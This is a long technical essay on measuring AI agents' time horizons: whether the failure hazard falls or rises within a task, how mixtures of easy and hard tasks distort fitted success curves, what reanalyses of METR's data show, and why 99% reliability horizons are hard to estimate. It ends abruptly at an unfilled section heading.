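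In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis because the curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. With a shape parameter below 1, agents would do better than a half-life predicts on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones.

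Halving the hazard at every moment doubles an AI agent's time horizons only if the hazard is constant. The web version of Ord's essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), states that it doubles the horizons at all success rates, whatever the survival curve. But on a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long. The horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% still grow by the same factor as long as the shape stays the same. In METR's first study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, which fits a Weibull hazard that shrinks by the same proportion at every moment. This agrees with Hamilton's fits, in which the shape changed little from older AI models to newer ones while the overall level of the hazard fell.

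Recent figures fit this less well. The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about ten times for Opus 4.6, but METR has too few long tasks, so the slope for Opus 4.6 is uncertain.

### How a mixture of tasks can look like a falling hazard

METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, not how many agents were still on course 30 minutes into a two-hour task. The success rate at 30 minutes comes from different tasks, which take people 30 minutes in total. To estimate a hazard from the curve, an analyst has to assume that those tasks are equivalent to the first 30 minutes of the longer ones, and that all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

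Suppose instead that half the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. The agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and eight hours on the easy ones, so its hazard is constant within each task. The last column gives the risk of failure per hour that an analyst would calculate from the average for the interval since the previous row.

| Human time | Hard tasks completed | Easy tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent risk per hour |
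|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 16 hours | under 0.01% | 25% | 13% | 8% |

The apparent risk falls from 29% to 8% an hour, although the real risk stays at 50% on hard tasks and 8% on easy ones. The agent completes almost none of the long hard tasks, so nearly all its successes at eight hours and beyond are on easy tasks, and the apparent risk approaches the rate for easy tasks. The mixture's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 25 minutes and its 80% horizon is 37 minutes. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape parameter of 0.83, well inside the range Hamilton found for leading AI models.

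Engineers see the same effect when a batch of parts contains some defective units, which produces the early part of the bathtub curve. Zhao notes that demographers and statisticians have long known about it, and Ord's 2025 essay raised it in a footnote. The effect also weakens the argument that changed Ord's mind, because all the AI models attempted largely the same tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would push every model's shape below 1. Shapes below 1 for every model therefore aren't evidence that the hazard falls within a task.

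Agents find some kinds of task much harder than others of the same length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight AI models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. The average score, which included partial credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so a single hazard per human minute could not describe both kinds of task.

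Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's 15-minute tasks may be only slightly harder for AI models than its 4-minute ones. If so, the more likely explanation is that the 4-minute tasks are unusually hard for their length, or the 15-minute tasks unusually easy. Reading the results as a survival curve would instead mean that an agent almost never fails between the fourth minute and the fifteenth, then starts failing again.

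A commenter on the LessWrong post *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* suggests further explanations. The instructions may be about as hard to understand for short tasks as for long ones, which would make short tasks look riskier per minute. Long tasks may contain more repetition and offer more ways to solve them. Researchers may also have underestimated how long the shortest tasks take people.

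### Which hazards fit the same curve?

Zhao worked out how much one can learn about the hazard within tasks from a success curve. In Zhao's model, the hazard on every task follows the same pattern over time, multiplied by that task's difficulty, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. The within-task shape is the Weibull shape of the hazard on a single task, not the shape of the curve averaged over tasks.

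Mixing easy and hard tasks can only make the average curve shallower, so the curve sets only a lower limit on the within-task shape. A logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task shape of β or more, and a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 is compatible with any within-task shape of 0.6 or more. Hamilton's results therefore exclude only hazards that fall faster than the fitted curve suggests. The hazard within a task could still fall more slowly, stay constant or rise.

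For example, agents with within-task shapes of 0.8, 1 and 2 can all have a logistic success curve with a slope of 0.8, if the mix of difficulties differs for each. Collecting more tasks would not help distinguish the agents, because the three curves are identical.

Anyone who has the 50% and 80% horizons can do a simple check. On a logistic curve, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and a smaller fraction when β is lower:

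- If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within tasks may be falling, constant or rising.
- If it is exactly a quarter, a falling hazard is excluded.
- If it is more than a quarter, only a rising hazard is possible.

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 is too close to the boundary to be informative.

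The check also assumes that the whole curve is logistic, and the curve for the two-group mixture above isn't. Its ratio of 0.26 would point to a rising hazard, even though every hazard in the mixture is constant. A ratio slightly above a quarter is therefore weak evidence of a rising hazard.

### What pairs of runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task gives information that the curve lacks, because both runs face the same difficulty. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. The chance that both one-hour runs succeed should then equal the single-run success rate at two hours, whatever the mix of tasks. In the two-group example, both runs succeed on 25% of the hard one-hour tasks and 84% of the easy ones. The average is 55%, which matches the table's figure for single runs at two hours.

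If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the agent does worse on single two-hour runs than on pairs of one-hour runs. If the hazard falls, the agent does better on the two-hour runs. For a within-task shape s, both runs in a pair succeed as often as a single run on a task 2^(1/s) times as long. That multiple is 4 for a shape of 0.5, 2 for a shape of 1, and 1.4 for a shape of 2.

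The same reasoning applies to the four-run horizons in the previous section, which were shorter than the single-run horizons by a factor of about 2.35. A constant hazard would give a factor of 4. In Zhao's model, the ratio of 2.35 corresponds to a within-task shape of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises during a task.

An evaluator has to detect small differences. For the three agents with a slope of 0.8, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task at the 50% horizon is 33% if the shape is 0.8, 36% if it is 1, and 43% if it is 2. Anything else that makes the runs agree, such as a fault that affects both, would also raise this chance and make the hazard appear to rise.

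### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied this method to the runs that METR has published, covering 33 AI models on the original tasks and 20 on Time Horizon 1.1. The results depend on several assumptions:

- Two runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account.
- The mix of difficulties does not change with task length.
- The success curve is logistic.
- METR did not choose which runs to repeat or exclude on the basis of their results.
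- The first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

The data cannot confirm any of these assumptions. Assuming they hold, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard for any AI model in any version of the analysis. Zhao does not treat this as proof that there is no decline.

Zhao defined leading AI models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. For these models, the hazard often appeared to rise. Opus 4.6 had an estimated within-task shape of 1.9 (95% interval 1.1 to 3.4). The table counts the leading models whose entire interval was above 1.

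| Runs or tasks included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks timed by people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

On Time Horizon 1.1, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when the analysis uses only human-timed tasks. Fewer tasks widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the AI models Zhao could analyse on Time Horizon 1.1, the median shape fell from about 1.5 with all tasks to 1.3 with human-timed tasks, and was close to 1 with estimated times.

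The evidence is therefore strong only when the two kinds of task are combined. Most of METR's longest tasks have estimated times, so the mix of tasks changes with length, which could violate the second assumption. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but could not confirm either. Until someone does, the Time Horizon 1.1 result is weak evidence of a rising hazard. The original tasks give somewhat better evidence, but from only five leading AI models.

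Zhao also reports that an anonymous paper under review independently reached a similar conclusion, with corrected shapes above 1. That paper also used METR's data and had to assume that difficulty does not vary with length, so it doesn't resolve the problem.

Without the prefix assumption, a shape above 1 could mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. A four-hour task might be more than twice as risky as a two-hour task because it is harder from the first minute, even if the hazard stays constant as the agent works. Zhao proved that when final results are compatible with the prefix assumption, no analysis of those results alone can distinguish this explanation from a hazard that rises during the task.

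### Experiments that vary only the length

Researchers can avoid much of the mixture problem by generating tasks that repeat one operation, so that tasks of the same length are nearly alike. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used three such tasks in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. In the simplest, the AI model replaced each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. The team tested five AI models, including GPT-5, without tools, usually on about 100 problems at each length.

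A constant error rate per step did not fit any of the 19 combinations of AI model and task that had curves. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed, at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 elements. This is the opposite of METR's shallow curves, as we would expect if those curves are shallow because they combine tasks of different difficulty.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found the same pattern with eight repetitive tasks, three AI models and about 200,000 prompts. They attribute it to attention, which a language model uses to weight earlier text when producing the next word. In their theory, small errors in these weights add up over a long input and produce a wrong answer only when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy is therefore close to 100% for short inputs and then drops as they get longer. Their formula fitted most of the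 tasks well but failed completely on one.

Both studies compare separate tasks of different lengths, so they can't show whether an agent is more likely to fail at later steps than at early ones, or more likely to fail at every step of a longer task. Distinguishing between the two requires checking each step within a run.

Sinha and colleagues asked AI models to keep a running sum. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the new total. The models didn't have to plan or use outside knowledge, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

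To find out why, they replaced the AI models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This effect makes agents less reliable after a mistake, but it doesn't raise the hazard, which covers only the first failure. Only the tests with an error-free history are relevant to the hazard. In those tests, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard did rise. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate.

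One run can also combine several hazards. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated three tasks that an AI model performed over a long series of records: recognising codes it had seen before, processing the current record and keeping a count. Errors in recognising codes increased as the run went on, processing errors stayed roughly level, and the count was never wrong. Later steps were harder because some of the codes were further back and because the model more often mistook new codes for repeats. Its recall of codes from a fixed distance back did not get worse.

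### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption directly with a chain of arithmetic based on one of Raju and Netrapalli's tasks. The AI model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. Starting from 3, for example, multiplying by 2 and adding 1 gives 7. The 24-step version of each chain is identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps must come from the rest of the prompt or from chance.

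The first experiment ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, eight times on each version of 100 chains. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps, a difference of 15.5 percentage points (95% interval 10.7 to 20.1). It did worse in the longer version on 65 chains, better on 17 and equally well on 18. Zhao repeated the comparison on two new sets of chains and found differences of 9.5 to 14 points.

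The prefix assumption therefore fails on this task. Most of the effect came from the longer lists. In one experiment, Zhao always asked for 24 values but supplied lists of either 24 or 48 entries. The longer lists reduced accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words) to the prompt. Asking for more steps made little difference. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to about that of a short task.

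Zhao ran the same test on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It was so accurate on the shorter chains that Zhao doubled the lengths to 48 and 96 steps. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer task, and the longer lists accounted for about half of the difference. In 69 of the 800 longer runs, the model gave no usable answer, which Zhao counted as a failure. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the difference would have been at least 22.8 points.

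A test that does not need the prefix assumption also shows that the hazard rose within runs. If the hazard on each chain never rose, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the chance of getting all 48 right was an average of 50 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the equivalent shortfall on 96 steps was 13 points. These averages show that the hazard rose on some chains, but not necessarily on most.

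So longer tasks can be harder from the start and also become riskier as they go on. An analyst with only final results would attribute both effects to a rising hazard. In one experiment, Zhao estimated a within-task shape of 7.5 from final results at different lengths, but 4.2 from the steps within runs. The same error could affect the reanalysis of METR's data if METR's longer tasks are harder from the start, perhaps because they come with more files or longer instructions.

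We don't know how far these results apply to real agents. Zhao tested two fairly small AI models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools, whereas an agent fixing software can run a test, see that it failed and try again. The size of the effect also varied between sets of chains. Nobody has shown whether a 30-minute software task resembles the first 30 minutes of a two-hour one. The experiments do show that the prefix assumption needs testing before anyone uses a success curve to describe how an agent's hazard changes over time.

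### Evidence that failure accelerates

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reports a rising hazard across 10,664 runs by nine AI models on four kinds of artificial task. Average per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. However, a constant success rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task.

Both findings can be correct if the step accuracies include steps taken after the first error, as they appear to. Mittal reports that the first error usually came about a third of the way through and that agents rarely recovered. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of error at each of 30 steps until it makes its first error, then gets every later step wrong. Its average accuracy would fall from about 90% over the first ten steps to about 60% over the last ten, without any change in the hazard.

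Mittal's projections are also hard to reconcile with the stated formula. They use an average success rate of 61% per step and give a 42% chance of completing eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The higher figure would make sense if Mittal had averaged separate curves for different AI models and tasks, some with a success rate near 100% per step, but then the projection would be another mixture.

Better evidence of acceleration comes from the one task in which the agents used tools. An agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of two and four steps, but its success rate fell to 87% on eight steps and 13% on sixteen. A constant hazard would imply 76% on sixteen. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 67% on eight steps to 27% on sixteen, also below the 45% that a constant hazard would imply.

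The published rates look like fractions of 15, so each may come from about 15 runs. That many runs would make the drop for Qwen2.5-72B convincing, but not the smaller drop for DeepSeek-V3. Eight of the nine models date from 2024. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning before each answer removed one cause of worsening performance, so newer agents may not decline in the same way.

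## What does a 50% horizon say about tasks that must almost always succeed?

An agent that pays invoices or deletes old customer records may have to succeed almost every time to be worth using. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 study, says that tasks need a success rate of 98% or more when reliability is critical and people can't easily check the result. The length of task an agent can do that reliably depends on both its 50% horizon and the slope of its success curve.

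### Two agents with a four-hour horizon

Suppose two agents have logistic success curves and the same 50% horizon of four hours, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other a slope of 1.5. An agent's horizon at success rate p is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon and β is its slope. At 80% success, the first agent's horizon is 4 × 0.25^(1/0.6) hours, or about 24 minutes, and the second's is 4 × 0.25^(1/1.5) hours, or about 95 minutes.

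| Required success rate | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 98% | 22 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of four and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 100. Similarly, two poisons with the same LD50 can have very different LD1s. On tasks much shorter than h, the chance of failure is roughly (t/h)^β, so reducing failures to a tenth requires tasks 10^(1/β) times shorter, which is 4.6 times for the steep agent and 46 times for the shallow one. The shallow agent is better only on tasks longer than four hours. It completes 30% of sixteen-hour tasks, while the steep agent completes 11%.

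METR's fitted slope for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.6. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's 50% and 80% horizons for two earlier models, GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes) and o3 (1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes). These imply slopes of about 0.8 for GPT-5 and 0.9 for o3. A slope of 1.5 would therefore be unusually steep for METR's tasks, though an agent might have one on a narrower set, such as one company's invoices, where tasks of the same length are about equally hard.

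### When agents fail easy tasks

The 99% horizons in the table are only as accurate as the logistic curve, on which the failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter. On that curve, the agent with a slope of 1.5 would fail a ten-second task about once in 55,000 attempts, but real agents fail easy tasks more often than that.

A few such failures can change the whole curve, because logistic regression finds the curve with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for each run is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the curve gave to the actual result. A failure adds 0.7 to the total if the curve gave a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 if it gave 99.9%. Suppose an agent fails one run in ten on a group of very short tasks. For those ten runs, a curve that gives a 99.9% chance of success has a total penalty of about 6.9, while a shallower curve that gives 97% has a penalty of only 3.8. The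 shallower curve will therefore have the smaller total penalty even if it fits longer tasks somewhat worse.

When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled, from about 1 hour 10 minutes to over 2 hours. The new curve of success rate against task length was steeper, with a slope of a little over 0.9 instead of 0.6. It stayed high up to longer tasks, but then fell faster and reached 50% at a shorter task length than before.

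Even the steeper curve underestimates the agent's success rate on short tasks. It puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes and predicts a failure rate of about 3% at 15 minutes, although in the altered data the agent never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This happens because a logistic curve can't stay at 100% up to 15 minutes and then fall gradually over several hours.

A shortage of long tasks can affect the horizon just as much. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) examines how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The fitted 50% horizon was 150 minutes because Astra scored so well on ten of the shorter benchmarks and the set had so few long tasks. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, with an assumed score of zero on each, cut the horizon to 19 minutes.

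### Other curves for the same results

METR also fitted Opus 4.6's results with several other curves:

- **A logistic with a ceiling.** METR multiplied the logistic by 0.995, so that the agent fails at least one run in 200 however easy the task. The choice came from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts.
- **A logistic with a shared slope.** Every AI model has its own 50% horizon but the same slope.
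- **The Weibull**, the curve family at the centre of the half-life debate.
- **The Cauchy**, an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% far more slowly than the logistic.
- **Local regression**, which assumes no formula and estimates success at each length from tasks of similar length.

The table gives approximate horizons for four of the curves. METR did not publish the 99% horizons, which come from extending each curve.

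| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 20 seconds |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 11 seconds |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 seconds |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes |

METR found that reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. The 99% horizons in the table differ by a factor of about 15, and other curves would widen that range. A Cauchy curve through 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% has a 99% horizon of less than a billionth of a billionth of a second, so no real task is short enough for a 99% success rate on that curve. The curve with a ceiling has no 99.9% horizon.

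The logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best in METR's test on held-out task families. Local regression did about as well as the Weibull and most of the other logistic curves. METR concluded that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 accuracy measures. Three of the measures score the 80% horizon directly. They give a penalty of 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.2 points for a success on a longer one. The shared slope did better on all three, which is good evidence that it gives more accurate 80% horizons than separate slopes.

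Accuracy on held-out tasks is a weaker guide to the 99% horizon than to the 50% horizon. Suppose a curve predicts 99% success on tasks that the agent completes 97% of the time. The agent fails three times as often as predicted, yet the mistake adds only 0.0004 to the average squared error. Predicting 60% when the true rate is 50% adds 0.01, 25 times as much. A curve can therefore have the lowest overall error and still give a 99% horizon that is wrong by a large factor.

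### Why the 80% horizon is not a second measurement

METR publishes an 80% horizon beside the 50% horizon, but Kwa warns that the two are not fully independent, because both come from the same curve with two adjustable numbers. This limits how well one can serve as a check on the other. Better results on long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, with the same number of runs at each length. A logistic curve passes through all three points, so the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The next version of the agent completes 50% of the eight-hour tasks and is otherwise unchanged. No logistic curve passes through all three new points, and the best fit has a 50% horizon of about five hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon has almost halved, although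 the agent does no worse at any length and still completes 80% of 30-minute tasks.

Kwa would prefer a flexible curve that can bend at several points but never rises as tasks get longer. METR had not adopted one, partly because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought and partly because the team wanted a method that was easy to understand. There were also too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters, and METR has to repeat the fit about 300,000 times, mostly to calculate confidence intervals. When METR later tried a separate flexible curve for each AI model, these curves predicted no better than the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve did predict better, probably because all the AI models shared it.

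Using the same slope for every AI model makes the 80% horizon more accurate, but it then adds no information beyond the 50% horizon. With METR's shared slope, the 80% horizon is about 19% of the 50% horizon for every model, so charts of the two would have exactly the same shape.

### A typical task and a random task

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained AI model). Differences in length may explain some of that gap, but the kind of work clearly matters too.

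Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, points out that this gives an 80% horizon two possible meanings. It could be the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a *typical* task, one of average difficulty for its length. Or it could be the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a *random* task, which may be easier or harder than average. Moss calls the second the marginal horizon.

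Suppose that the curve for the agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1.5 describes typical tasks, but that only a third of tasks at each length are typical. Another third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long, and the rest are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long. At 95 minutes, the agent completes 80% of the typical tasks, 11% of the hard ones and 99% of the easy ones, for an average of 63%. The easy tasks raise the average only slightly, since success can't exceed 100%, while the hard tasks lower it a lot. The average reaches 80% only at 28 minutes. The 50% horizon stays at four hours, because at that length the easy tasks raise the average exactly as much as the hard tasks lower it.

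An analyst who saw only the 50% and 80% horizons for random tasks would calculate a slope of about 0.65. The two agents with slopes of 0.6 and 1.5 might therefore be equally consistent on typical tasks and differ mainly in how varied their tasks are. The analyst would also underestimate the 99% horizon, which is 2.3 minutes for this mixture but about 12 seconds on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.65.

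Moss estimated both kinds of horizon from METR's data, using a version of item-response theory in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and 48 seconds for a random one, compared with the 15 minutes or so that METR had reported. Moss argued that METR's figure described a typical task, so METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long for anyone interested in random tasks.

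Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, disagreed with Moss in the comments. METR fits its curve to every run at each length, on easy and hard tasks alike, so the variation in difficulty has already made the curve shallower. They said METR's 80% horizon is therefore closer to the 80% horizon for a random task. Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that the figure was a proper estimate for random tasks either.

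Barry had done a similar analysis that also estimated horizons for random tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had overestimated the variation in difficulty by including tasks whose human times were only estimates. An error in a task's human time makes the task look unusually easy or hard for its length. METR's later work on noise in the human times also suggested that its 80% horizons were somewhat too short.

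Moss's distinction is sound, and a user who doesn't know how hard the next task will be needs the horizon for a random task. But the factor of ten is the gap between Moss's two definitions, and is not good evidence that METR's published figures are ten times too long.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

The very short tasks needed to measure a 99% horizon are harder to design and time, according to METR, and the result would depend more on the choice of method. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, but its entire set has only 228.

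If an agent fails 1% of the time, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 299. So 299 independent successes in a row are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 20% takes 14 successes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one run fails, the 1% standard requires 473 runs instead of 299.

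A good agent can also fail this test. If an evaluator rejects any agent that fails even once in 299 runs, an agent that fails once in a thousand runs on average, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of being rejected.

Repeating a few tasks many times does not solve the problem, because repeated runs of the same task usually give the same result. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent eight times on each of 38 tasks and sees 304 successes. If the agent always gives the same result on a given task, the evaluator has only 38 independent results and can conclude only that the agent fails fewer than about 7.6% of tasks. This is why Kwa asks for diverse tasks. Testing 300 similar tasks could miss the kind that the agent gets wrong.

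Broken tasks also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks have faulty instructions or reject correct answers, even a perfect agent scores 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa says the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%.

Safety engineers found a similar limit when testing flight software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone can't establish the reliability such software needs. Regulators expect the most dangerous failures to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one computer.

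Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related point in the same year. If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Similarly, an evaluator who starts with no opinion about an agent's success rate and then sees 299 successes in 299 runs should put the chance of at least one failure in the next 299 at about 50%.

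A 99% standard is much less demanding than the one for aircraft. Testing it with 300 good tasks is affordable if each takes a person a minute, but would be far more expensive if each took a day. Evaluators also don't know in advance which task lengths to test. The estimates above for Opus 4.6's 99% horizon, for example, range from 8 seconds to 4 minutes.

### Do higher thresholds follow the same trend?

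METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. For logistic curves, this is true if the slope stays the same, because each horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

But the fitted curves of recent AI models have become shallower. The table compares two models that Anthropic released a year apart. Its 99% horizons come from extending METR's curves.

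| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 59 minutes | 12 hours | 12 times as long |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 1 h 10 min | almost 5 times as long |
| 99% horizon | 40 seconds | 20 seconds | half as long |

METR enlarged its task set and corrected its curve-fitting mistake between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough. The mistake had made the curves too shallow, so correcting it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably lengthen that model's 99% horizon and make the decline look larger.

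Even so, this is not good evidence that agents have become less reliable on very short tasks. If Opus 4.6 had failed no tasks under 15 minutes, its fitted 99% horizon would be about four minutes, six times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A few failures on easy tasks therefore determine whether the 99% horizon appears to rise or fall. Fitting the models with a shared slope would force the 99% horizon to rise by the same factor as the 50% horizon. METR's data neither confirm nor contradict its expectation.

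The 50% and 80% horizons could also keep doubling together while the 99% horizon stayed at zero. This would happen if an agent failed 2% of all tasks, however short, for a reason that persisted across versions. Evaluators would have to measure success on very short tasks directly to detect this, because a logistic curve assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter.

Evidence from real work suggests that even the 80% horizon may not follow the benchmark trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. Naam's comparisons imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation of METR's results gives 26.7 hours for the best AI models of September 2026. When Naam compared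 the same AI models, the extrapolated horizons were still 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The extrapolation converts scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index into horizons, so it is not a METR measurement. Real research is also messier than METR's tasks, which shortens horizons at every success rate. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. If that figure and Naam's 12 minutes describe the same agents and the same kind of work, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the slope is about 0.6. Most of the gap Naam found would then come from a shorter 50% horizon, and the rest from the shallow slope.

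Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. That is a short period, and researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

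## Which part of the success curve does a decision depend on?

The success rate a user needs from an agent depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 to the user and a failure that nobody notices costs c. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average value of giving it the task is

p − (1 − p) · c

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a failure loses as much as a success gains, c is 1 and the break-even success rate is 50%. It rises to 80% when c is 4 and to 99% when c is 99. The 50% time horizon is therefore the right number for someone whose c is 1.

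The same rule applies to an agent whose success rate is known. Delegation is worthwhile as long as c is less than the odds of success. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at checking training runs, so delegating that task is worthwhile if the loss from an unnoticed failure is less than 3.8 times the gain. For code that runs trained AI models, they succeed 25% of the time, so the loss has to be less than a third of the gain.

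Short tasks can have the highest c. If a success saves the time the task would have taken and a failure always destroys eight hours of work, c is 1 for an eight-hour task and 96 for a five-minute task. The five-minute task then needs a success rate of about 99%.

### How checking changes the threshold

Suppose a reviewer checks each result at a cost of k and catches a share d of the failures. If a failure that the reviewer catches does no further harm, the break-even success rate is

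((1 − d) · c + k) / (1 + (1 − d) · c)

The table applies this to a task with c = 99 and a review that costs a tenth of the task's value. The last column is for an agent with a logistic success curve, a 50% time horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6.

| Review | Success rate needed | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 7 seconds |
| Catches 90% of failures | 92% | 4 minutes |
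| Catches 99% of failures | 55% | almost 3 hours |

If the reviewer is good enough, the decision depends on the middle of the curve, where evaluators have the most data. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never rejects good work and checks long and short tasks equally well.

### When one success is enough

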